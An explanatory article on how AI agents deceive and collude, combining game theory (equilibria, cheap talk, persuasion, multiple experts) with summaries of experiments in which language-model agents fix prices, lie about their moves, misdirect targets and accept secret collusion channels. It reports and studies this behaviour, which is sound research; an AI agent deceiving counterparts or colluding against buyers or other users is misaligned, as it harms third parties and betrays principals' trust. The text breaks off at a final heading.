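# Deception and collusion among AI agents: game-theoretic models, detection and robust rules

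## Games, agents and equilibrium

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, today usually a language model with tools and memory. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Businesses and private users have begun to delegate buying, selling, scheduling and programming to agents, which increasingly interact with one another. Like people, these agents may deceive one another or collude. An agent deceives another when it influences its decision by giving it a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Agents collude when they act together for their own benefit at someone else's expense. Researchers analyse both with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

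Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, built a small simulated market in which sellers could collude. Five agents sold lots of an unnamed metal and five bought them, each for a different fictional company. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which put the competitive price at the midpoint, $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds and was instructed to make as much profit as possible for its company. In ten sessions the sellers could message one another every round, and in ten others they could not. No prompt suggested using the messages to fix prices. The sellers who could message each other still asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks grew more alike as the session went on. Sellers who could not message each other stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

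When sellers could message each other, their trades averaged $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. Their total profit was nevertheless lower, at about $451 compared with $613 (with wide, overlapping error ranges), presumably because high asks more often failed to find a buyer.

Suppose an auditor tests one of these sellers alone against a scripted buyer. The seller asks for a high price and lowers it slowly, as its owner wants, so the transcript contains nothing objectionable. The harm to buyers comes from the five sellers' asks taken together, and it appears only when all five are in the same market. Similarly, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, no single firm's records can settle whether agents collude.

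Even where nobody colludes, an agent's results depend on its counterpart. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's models negotiated sales of 69 employees' real belongings and closed 186 deals without human approval. In parallel trial runs, a weaker model bargained for some employees. Sellers with the stronger model got $24.18 on average from buyers with the weaker one, and $18.63 from buyers with the stronger one. The employees rated both models' deals as equally fair. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, concludes that failures of interaction cannot be reduced to failures of individual agents, so governance should address the whole system.

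### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses among its options at random with fixed probabilities.

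Take a stripped-down version of the metal market, with two sellers and two buyers. Each buyer wants one lot and will pay any price up to $100. A lot is still worth $80 to a seller, and each seller has enough stock for both buyers. The sellers choose between asking $90 and asking $96. Both buyers go to the cheaper seller, or to one each if the asks are equal. The profits in dollars, with seller A's first, are:

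| | B asks $90 | B asks $96 |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks $90** | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| **A asks $96** | 0, 20 | 16, 16 |

If B asks $96, A earns 16 by matching and 20 by undercutting. If B asks $90, A earns 10 by matching and nothing by asking more. A's best response is $90 in both cases, and B's position is the same. Both asking $90 is therefore a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing its own. In symbols, the strategies s* form an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

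uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ* stands for what all the others do. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

Both sellers would be better off at $96, a supracompetitive price, meaning one above what competing sellers would reach in a one-off game. The equilibrium still holds because neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. Nash stated that his theory assumes there are no coalitions, with each participant acting "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". A message channel between the sellers breaks that assumption but does not by itself change the outcome. The messages are cheap talk, meaning they cost nothing to send and bind nobody, so a seller who has just promised to ask $96 still earns more by asking $90.

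The sellers in the table can gain from each other, since their joint profit can be 20 or 32. Players in a zero-sum game cannot, because whatever one wins the other loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten who use the second, and cobras kill one in five at the third. The pursuer can follow any reasoning the fugitive uses to pick a bridge, so the fugitive's way out is to choose at random. If the pursuer cares only whether the fugitive dies, a fugitive who takes the safe bridge with probability 30%, the rocks with 33% and the cobras with 37% survives about 59% of the time wherever the pursuer waits. No mix guarantees 60%.

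Equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games always come with a guarantee like this (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*), but in other games they may not. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium strategy because it works well when everyone else does it, but it is dangerous where everyone else drives on the right.

Players also know things that other players do not, and without this private information they would have little to deceive each other about. In Project Deal, each agent learned from an interview what its owner hoped to get or was willing to pay, and the agent it was dealing with had to guess. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that decide for themselves, may keep information private, and affect one another through messages or a shared environment.

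### Games that go on

Sellers in a market usually trade more than once. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and what they do in one round can depend on what the others did in earlier rounds. Suppose each seller in the table asks $96 as long as the other has always done so, and $90 forever after the first undercut. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a seller gives to the next round relative to the present one. Sticking to $96 is worth 16/(1 − δ). Undercutting brings 20 once and 10 in every later round, which is worth 20 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Sticking to $96 is worth at least as much as undercutting when δ is 0.4 or more, so sellers with even moderate patience can hold the high price as an equilibrium without a contract or any communication. If both know which round is the last, the high price is no longer an equilibrium. Nobody can punish an undercut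 in the final round, so both ask $90 there. They then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A repeated game still assumes that the situation resets each time. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) describes a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game. In the metal auction, the *state* is everything true of the market at a given moment: standing bids and asks, the agents' private notes, and the messages among the sellers. An *observation* is the part of the state that one agent can see. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as placing an ask or sending a message. The agents' combined actions move the market to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and bring each agent a *reward*, here its profit for the round. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing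 its next action based on what it has observed so far, usually by giving each action a probability. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a function that specifies which agents may message which others, and when. Only this function differed between the two sets of auction sessions.

Language-model agents are hard to describe in these terms. An agent's policy depends on its training, prompt, memory and tools, and nobody can write it down. Its "reward" may be only a sentence in the prompt about maximising profit. Computing an equilibrium is also hard in general, even for games much simpler than a market. Experimenters therefore tend to work out a benchmark for an idealised game, such as the $90 in the auction, and measure how far the agents' results are from it. A gap can have several causes. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026)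 reports that markets of language-model agents settle at the competitive equilibrium less well than markets of people do, and treats collusion as only one possible obstacle.

### The agent's policy and the designer's rules

If each seller in the earlier pricing table could sell only one lot, undercutting would no longer win a second customer. A seller would earn 10 by asking $90 and 16 by asking $96, whatever the other did. Both would therefore ask $96 in equilibrium, without needing any understanding with each other.

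Agrawal and colleagues' auction had the same limit of one lot a round, though its buyers could hold out for a lower price. A pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a similar market and a newer model. In every session all five sellers asked the same price each hour, yet only one session was trading above $92; the others were trading between $86.68 and $90.50. *Sticky Collusion* attributes this to the one-lot rule, under which no seller gains by undercutting, so nothing pulls the price back to the competitive level. Identical asks are therefore weak evidence of collusion in a market like this.

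A rule of this sort is part of the mechanism, the set of rules a designer chooses to turn participants' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. The auction's mechanism matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the two, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 produced a trade at $93. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about.

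Researchers can study a mechanism by changing it while keeping the agents the same. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), every trader runs on the same model with the same instruction to maximise its own utility and owe the others nothing, and only the marketplace's mechanism changes. Huang and colleagues also kept the agents the same in their test of a queue for computing time. Three agents each needed ten hours on one processor, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other, using up all the cheap hours and leaving the second unable to finish. With a fee of $80 per use, the alliance lasted only one exchange, and fewer runs ended with an agent shut out. There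 were few trials, but the agents had the same jobs and budgets in both versions.

An owner can also change its agent's policy by rewriting the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this too, in a ten-round price game among three sellers. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five after adding a patient, reward-seeking persona. With so few runs, the ranking of the prompts means little. Their more informative observation is that warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed when the behaviour still increased the agent's payoff and nothing in the environment enforced the warning.

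A policy or a mechanism can be designed to be robust, meaning that it performs acceptably against the worst behaviour in a stated class. The fugitive's mix of bridges is a robust policy when the class is anything one pursuer might do. If two pursuers agree to cover two different bridges, the same mix gets the fugitive across only about 30% of the time. Similarly, a mechanism might be robust against any single liar but fail against a pair of them. Anyone claiming robustness should therefore specify the largest coalition, or group of agents choosing their actions jointly, that the claim covers.

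The measures each party can take depend on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. An owner whose agent trades in an open environment can make the agent's policy more robust but cannot change the rules.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

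Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to choose compatible actions. In one experiment, two driving models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

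Conflict, in the broad sense, occurs when agents with differing goals reach an outcome that could be improved for one of them without making it worse for another. Exhausting a shared fishery is a standard example. Conflict can be hard to distinguish from coordination failure among agents with the same goals, since agents working for different users may share some goals and not others. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that merely giving each user a separate agent can create problems of both kinds.

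Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Five agents that exchange messages and agree on a common plan are doing their job if they are delivery robots dividing up a city, but they are colluding if they are rival sellers agreeing on a price. Collusion depends on the system's purpose as well as the agents' conduct, so a transcript alone is not enough to identify it. Two failures, collusion within one side of a market and conflict between the two sides, can also occur in the same session. In the metal market, whenever a seller held out for a high price and missed a trade, the conflict lost $20 that the buyer and seller could have shared, in addition to the effects of any collusion.

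This section covers collusion and conflict that works through deception. Hammond and colleagues classify deception under information asymmetries, or differences in what agents know, which can lead to several kinds of failure. They do not treat it as a separate failure mode. Miscoordination matters mainly as the innocent explanation to rule out before inferring collusion or deception.

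## What counts as one agent deceiving another

Philosophers usually require deception to be intentional. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, this excludes cases where one agent misleads another by accident. A definition based on belief and intention is awkward to apply to software, because nobody can read an agent's beliefs or intentions directly from its code. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) therefore restated the definition in terms of behaviour.

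A structural causal game is a game drawn as a diagram. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and what each agent can see when it decides. Given the diagram and the players' policies, one can work out what an agent would have done had it known some further fact, or had another agent's choice never been in doubt. In such a game, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

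1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

"Believes" and "intentionally" have technical meanings here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it known φ to be false. S intentionally causes T's decision if S acted to bring about that decision, meaning that S would have acted differently if T were going to make the same decision anyway.

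### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example is a small war game. S is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise. S knows which, and T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T, having seen this, attacks or holds off. S gets 2 if T holds off, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and otherwise nothing. The payoffs, with S's first, are:

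| | T attacks | T holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong S defends** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Strong S retreats** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Weak S defends** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Weak S retreats** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, because T would then attack. T cannot tell the two types apart when both defend, so it does best not to attack, which is the right choice 90% of the time.

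Now suppose S is weak. If T were never going to attack, S would retreat and collect 3. It defends only to prevent an attack, which meets the first condition. T holds off, just as it would if it knew S was strong, and would attack if it knew S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, which is false. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on being strong. It therefore does not count as believing that it is strong, which meets the third condition.

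Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, turned these tests into an algorithm that checks whether S deceives T in each possible setting of a game. When they used it during training to reject every policy that failed the check, the agent learned the best honest policy in both of their toy games. They warn that exhaustive search may be intractable in larger games.

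The test for the third condition oddly implies that a weak S does not believe it is weak either, although it has just observed this. Any agent that behaves the same way whatever the facts counts as not believing them. A sales agent that recommends one product to every customer would count as not believing its own recommendation, even if all the evidence it had ever seen was favourable.

### Mistakes, bluffs and silence

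Under this definition, honest errors are not deception. Ward and colleagues imagine a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time but misjudges one shot and wrongly calls it in. The player now has a false belief and the umpire meant the player to accept the call, but the umpire believed it too, so the third condition is not met. In another example, one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted the other submarine to steer correctly, so it did not intend the decision that followed.

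A language model that makes up a fact may believe it. To tell whether the model is lying, researchers need some evidence of what it takes to be true when it has no reason to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model several related questions and checks that the answers agree. A contrary statement can count as a lie only if they do. Larger models passed this check more often, which makes lying in this sense easier to detect in them.

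A bluff, by contrast, is usually deception. The weak S that defends is bluffing, and it meets all three conditions. Whether anyone should object to a bluff depends on the rules of the game and on what the agent's principal wants. Poker players expect bluffs, and so do many people haggling over a price.

Whether a bluff counts as deception is less clear when the target expects bluffing. In a version of the war game where only 30% of signallers are strong, T would always attack if every weak S still defended. In one equilibrium, a weak S defends with probability 3/7, and T attacks half the time when it sees a defence. Of every 100 signallers, 30 strong ones and 30 weak ones then defend, so a defending S is equally likely to be strong or weak. T knows exactly how often S bluffs but can still be wrong about a particular S. By the definition, T "believes" that S is strong only when it happens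 not to attack.

Experimenters often count lies by comparing what agents announce with what they then do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that, in a simulated competition for natural resources, 44% of agents' declarations about their next move were dishonest even without explicit permission to lie, and 65% were dishonest with it. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. But such a mismatch is not deception if the agent changed its plan after the announcement.

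*When Agents Lie* separates the two by having each agent write a private plan before its public announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already in the private plans. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, suspected that the experimental protocol might itself encourage such planning, so they used a resource-gathering simulation with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. They still classed 28.65% of messages among agents with fully aligned goals as deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents. This is strange if deception means misleading others for gain, since aligned agents have little to gain from it. Some of those messages may have been mistakes, or attempts to help by saying something not quite true.

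Withholding information is deception only if the silence leaves a false belief in place. In Project Deal, an agent that did not reveal its owner's lowest price left the other agent uncertain but not mistaken. If a seller's agent knows that a bicycle's frame is cracked, sees that the buyer believes it is sound, and stays quiet so that the sale goes through, all three conditions for deception hold.

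An earlier definition, from *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), is broader and does not refer to belief or intention. Roughly, S has an incentive to deceive T about a fact if S gains by influencing T's choice but, if T could see the fact, S would have no such influence and T would choose differently. This covers an agent that keeps others from information it does not have itself, which the later definition handles less naturally. Ward and colleagues suggest that such a demanding standard suits safety-critical systems, but it seems too broad for deciding whether an agent lied to a customer.

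### Belief and intention from behaviour

Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, where accepting it means acting as though one were certain of it. Ward and colleagues use "belief" to mean acceptance. This lets them avoid the dispute over whether an AI system has a mind, and they argue that acceptance is the right notion for agents that are trying to influence one another's behaviour.

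However, the acceptance test ignores degrees of confidence. In the original war game, T learns nothing from seeing S defend, because S defends whether it is strong or weak. T still thinks S is 90% likely to be strong, as it did beforehand. One could reasonably say that T took a sensible risk and lost. The 2022 paper has a more extreme case, in which an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with its human overseer or not. The system helps either way, and the overseer leaves it running because shutting it down would be no better. By the acceptance test, the overseer believes that the system is aligned, even though the probability is only 50%. Ward and colleagues concede that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise.

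They also concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. In a toy game, one can calculate what an agent would do if it knew φ to be false, but with a language model, an experimenter has to state in the prompt that φ is false and run the model again. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a described situation as an instruction to play a role. The second run may therefore reveal little about what the model believed in the first.

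There is some evidence that ascribing beliefs to models works anyway. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models to judge whether patients should have a test for kidney disease, which player was the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and how social-science experiments had turned out. They asked the model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per setting, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number, the model's degree of belief, and predicted the other answers from it. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. Estimating a second number as well did not noticeably improve the predictions.

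However, these models had no reason to hide anything. In the Werewolf questions, the model always took the role of an ordinary player, never the werewolf. A belief that shows up reliably in candid answers may be much harder to recover from an agent trying to conceal it.

Intention is even harder to establish. *DecepEval* (2026) comes fairly close to the test in the definition. It contains 1,532 tasks from 28 professional scenarios, each in a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. The tasks come with explicit facts, which help to separate deception from incompetence. These additions increased deception across the nine leading models tested. If a model misleads only when it has something to gain, the gain is probably part of the reason. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that behavioural definitions are too coarse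 to establish whether deception explains a model's choice, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) advises caution in using the word "deception" unless an experiment can show that the model privately represented the truth.

One option is to define deception without requiring intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts any signal that gives the receiver a false belief and leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the system that sent it. This definition is good enough for measuring harm, since a buyer who overpays loses the same amount whether or not the seller meant to mislead. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because better information should correct an agent that misleads by mistake but could help an agent that misleads on purpose do so more effectively.

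### When talk can be believed

This leaves open why a target would believe a signaller that has its own interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this problem. In the model, an informed sender can communicate only through cheap talk, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose a factory will need somewhere between 0 and 1 tonne of metal next month, with every amount equally likely. The supplier's agent knows the amount, θ, and the factory's agent has to choose an order, a. The factory wants to order exactly what it needs. The supplier would like it to order a little more, by a bias b, here 0.1 tonne. Their payoffs are

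u_factory = −(a − θ)² and u_supplier = −(a − θ − b)².

The supplier's agent cannot credibly report the exact need. If the factory's agent believed its figures, the supplier's agent would add 0.1 to each. The factory's agent would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the supplier's agent a reason to add even more.

A vaguer message can work. Suppose the supplier's agent says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some amount x. On hearing "low", the factory's agent orders the average of the low range, x/2. On hearing "high", it orders (1 + x)/2. For the supplier's agent to be content with this, it must be indifferent when the need is exactly x, which means that its ideal order, x + b, lies halfway between the two:

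x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the orders are 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A supplier whose customer needs 0.3 tonne wants an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both orders. The supplier's agent therefore prefers to say "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above.

Three messages are impossible at this bias. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4 tonne. Even if the lowest range had no length, the other two would add up to 1.2 tonnes, which exceeds the total range of 1 tonne. At a bias of 0.25, the dividing line between "low" and "high" reaches zero, and at or above that bias no message conveys anything.

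Even the crude split cuts the factory's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031, and the supplier gains just as much. Both messages are vague but true, and the factory's agent interprets them correctly. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.

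Believable talk is possible here but never guaranteed. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In a zero-sum game, talk never improves on the babbling outcome. The analysis changes when there are several informed senders, because the receiver can compare their reports.

The factory's agent knows the supplier's bias and allows for it. Lies succeed more easily when the motive for them is rare and hidden. In a second game from Sahbane and colleagues, T bets on whether a number is 0, 1 or 2, after S, which knows the number, sends a report. Nine times in ten, S benefits only from a correct bet. Otherwise, S gains more if T picks a particular wrong number, and T cannot tell which case it is in. T wins 90% of its bets if it always follows the reports and a third if it guesses, so it keeps following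 them and the occasional lie succeeds.

### Persuasion without lies

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender chooses its message after learning the facts. Wolitzky outlines another model, Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits in advance to how it will gather and report information. This commitment gives the sender more influence, even though it never says anything false.

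Suppose a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor could instead choose an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, tell the judge how it works, and report every result truthfully. Of 100 defendants, it would incriminate 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge would put the chance of guilt at 50% after each incriminating result and convict. The conviction rate would be 60%, twice the share of guilty defendants. No investigation could produce a higher rate, because at least half of those convicted have to be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

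These proportions match those in the war game with 30% strong signallers, where 30 strong and 30 weak ones defended. In that game, T attacked half of those that defended, because S could not commit to bluffing only three times in seven. If T had never attacked after a defence, every weak S would have defended. The prosecutor, by contrast, fixes the investigation before anyone knows the result, so the judge can convict every time without encouraging more bluffing.

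Read literally, the acceptance test implies that the prosecutor deceives the judge about the 30 innocent people convicted. The judge acts as though they were guilty, and the prosecutor, who wants convictions either way, does not count as believing them guilty. That seems wrong, since the judge knows that half of all the convictions are mistaken. The case would be different if the prosecutor concealed how it had chosen the investigation, because the judge might then think the evidence was stronger than it was, even though every reported result was true.

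In *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested target agents that did not know their adviser's purpose. The targets ran on Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and explored a dungeon in a text-based role-playing game. Each had one of 36 profiles, which combined a moral outlook, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil", with a desire for wealth, safety, speed or exploration. Before acting, a target could ask an adviser one question. The adviser knew the target's profile and tried to steer the target towards an action that conflicted with that profile. In the comparison games, the targets had no adviser.

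A game counted as a success if the target scored at least 0.80 for acting in keeping with its profile. Targets succeeded in 39.3% of 1,438 games without an adviser and 32.0% of 1,425 games with the deceptive one. Explorers accounted for most of the decline, with their success rate dropping from 49.6% to 34.5%. The declines for the other three motives were about 4 to 5 points and not statistically significant. Yet explorers were also the least likely to follow the advice, doing so 58% of the time. Starace and Soule suggest that the advice did more harm when explorers followed it, because the adviser could present a harmful action as a discovery. Measuring only how often agents complied would therefore not have identified those harmed most.

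The experiment had no honest adviser for comparison, so distraction rather than deception could explain part of the drop. The size of the effect also depends on the scoring. For example, in *Which Truths to Tell*, a dissertation on the same work, Starace (2026) reports a fall in high performance from 71.6% to 57.8%.

Starace and Soule classified 88.5% of the adviser's 35,369 answers as misdirection, meaning true statements that draw attention to the harmful option, and 10.5% as fabrication. They conclude that fact-checking would miss most such deception. Their summary describes the 88.5% as a share of successful deceptions, but it is a share of all answers, including the roughly four in ten that targets ignored.

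Some of the "true statements" also look invented. In one example labelled as misdirection, a target asked how far away a knight was. The adviser ignored the question and said that joining the knight's patrols would bring a steady income and might uncover hidden treasures, but the printed description of the room mentions neither. Starace and Soule do not explain how they sorted the answers, so the actual share of true but misleading ones could be well below 88.5%.

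They also recorded the targets' actions rather than their beliefs. A target that joined the patrols may have believed this would keep it safe, or may simply have followed the adviser's suggestion. Only the first case is deception under Ward and colleagues' definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) measures the listener's false beliefs directly, which can help distinguish the two cases. Its measure matched people's judgements of deception better than four earlier measures did.

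## Several agents misleading one listener

The adviser in Starace and Soule's dungeon worked alone, and its targets had nobody else to ask. A listener with several advisers can compare their answers, and agreement among them is normally good evidence. If the advisers have coordinated, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and a listener who does not know about the coordination will be too confident.

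### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a buyer's agent wants to know whether a shipment of metal is pure, and starts out thinking that pure and impure are equally likely. It asks three inspectors, each of whom is right 70% of the time, and all three answer "pure". If their errors are independent, so that one inspector's mistake makes another's no more likely, this happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 when the metal is pure and 0.3³ = 0.027 when it is not. The even starting odds cancel out, and the probability that the metal is pure is

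0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93.

Now suppose that only one inspector examined the metal and the other two repeated its answer. All three then say "pure" with probability 0.7 if the metal is pure and 0.3 if it is not, so the probability of purity is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70.

A buyer's agent that wrongly assumes the three inspectors are independent will be 93% confident and wrong 30% of the time. It does even worse if the inspector behind the three answers works for the seller and would say "pure" regardless, because the answers then contain no information and the correct confidence is 50%.

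Usually the listener does not know whether its sources are independent. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that they are all repeating a single source, which is itself right 70% of the time. Its confidence after hearing a unanimous answer should then be:

| Sources that agree | Certainly independent | 10% chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 82% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |
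| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 70% |

Once four sources agree, each additional source that agrees makes the answer less believable. Ten independent sources that are each wrong 30% of the time would all give the right answer only about 3% of the time, while ten copies of one source always agree, so unanimity among that many fallible sources is mostly a sign of copying.

### Playing two senders against each other

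A second source can also help a listener, even if it has no new evidence, when the two sources have different interests or cannot coordinate. The previous section described a factory that needs between 0 and 1 tonne of metal and a supplier that knows the amount but wants the order to be 0.1 tonne too large. On its own, the supplier could credibly say only "low" or "high".

If a second supplier has the same knowledge and bias as the first, the factory can take their reports separately and order the lower figure. When the true need is 0.5 tonne and one supplier reports 0.5, the other gains nothing by reporting more, because the factory ignores the higher figure, and loses by reporting less. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, although both would like to exaggerate.

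The two suppliers can defeat this rule by agreeing to report 0.6. The factory then orders 0.6, the amount both want. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, since a lower report would shrink the order and a higher one would change nothing. They need only a single exchange of cheap talk to reach this agreement. Once the factory expects this, it in effect faces one supplier with a bias of 0.1 and can again learn only "low" or "high".

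The suppliers can coordinate without a private conversation if one can hear the other's report. The first says 0.6 and the second matches it. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyses this case with two experts who both know the truth exactly and speak once each, in turn and in public. It assumes that everyone knows both experts' biases and that the listener cannot commit in advance to how it will respond. When both experts are biased in the same direction, the listener does no better with two than with the less biased one alone.

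Experts with opposite biases are more useful. Suppose the second expert is a warehouse operator who wants the order to be 0.1 tonne too small. The factory orders whatever the supplier claims, but 0.2 tonne less if the warehouse objects. If the true need is 0.5, the warehouse wants an order of 0.4. When the supplier honestly claims 0.5, the warehouse has no reason to object, because objecting would cut the order to 0.3, which is no closer to 0.4. If the supplier claims 0.55, the warehouse gains by objecting, and the order falls to 0.35, which is less than the supplier would have got by being honest.

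A bigger lie still works, because if the supplier claims 0.8, the warehouse objects and the factory orders 0.6, which is what the supplier wanted. When the true need is above 0.8, the supplier can't tell a lie that big, because the factory never needs more than 1 tonne. Krishna and Morgan prove that, in their setting, opposed experts can reveal the truth completely over part of the range but never over all of it. If both experts are extreme enough, they reveal nothing. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with rebuttals can bring out the whole truth from opposed experts.

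Opposed experts also have less reason to collude, since any change to an honest order that pleases the supplier hurts the warehouse. If their biases are equal and opposite, the supplier can't offer a bribe for the warehouse's silence that benefits both, because the warehouse would always lose more than the supplier gained. If the supplier's bias were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the bribe would be worth paying.

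Language-model agents have shown some willingness to give up challenging a partner's claims. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used a bluffing game in which players lay cards face down and say what they are. Only the next player can challenge the claim, so a bluff is safer when that player is an ally. Agents were offered a secret channel to a partner, or secret hints that included advice not to challenge that partner, and both were described as unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted each offer at least 98% of the time. In games among four small models, the resulting alliances gained a lasting lead in points.

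### Two questions instead of one

The factory can do much better if it has two things to decide. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) still assumed that both experts know the truth and that the listener knows their biases, but had them report separately on a question with at least two dimensions.

Suppose the factory must choose both a quantity and a purity. The supplier agrees with the factory about purity but wants the quantity to be 0.1 higher than the factory does. A refiner agrees with the factory about quantity but wants the purity to be 0.1 higher. The factory asks the refiner about quantity and the supplier about purity. Each can influence only the figure on which it agrees with the factory, so both tell the truth.

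Real biases are rarely this tidy, but Battaglini shows that the method still works if the two experts' biases do not lie along one line. For each expert, the listener finds a combination of the two figures that the expert has no reason to misreport, and takes only that combination from that expert. Battaglini (2002) stresses that the size of the conflict does not matter. The equilibrium also holds if there is a small chance that an expert misreads the facts. The rule of ordering the lower figure fails in that case, because if honest suppliers sometimes make mistakes, two different reports show only that one of them erred, and the factory has no reason to trust the lower figure.

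Battaglini's method also fails if the agents coordinate. Suppose each party's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the figures and the values it wants. Under honest reports, the supplier and the refiner each lose 0.1² = 0.01 and the factory loses nothing. If they agree that the refiner will overstate the quantity by 0.05 and the supplier will overstate the purity by 0.05, each loses 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, half as much as before, and the factory is worse off.

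But the supplier and the refiner each have an incentive to break this agreement. If the supplier reports the purity honestly, it still benefits from the refiner's inflated quantity, and its loss falls to 0.0025. The refiner can gain in the same way, but if both break the agreement, their losses return to 0.01. They therefore need something to enforce it, such as a contract, repeated dealings or a common owner. The two suppliers who both reported 0.6 needed no enforcement, so the damage from communication between senders depends on the rule the listener uses.

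### One actor posing as many

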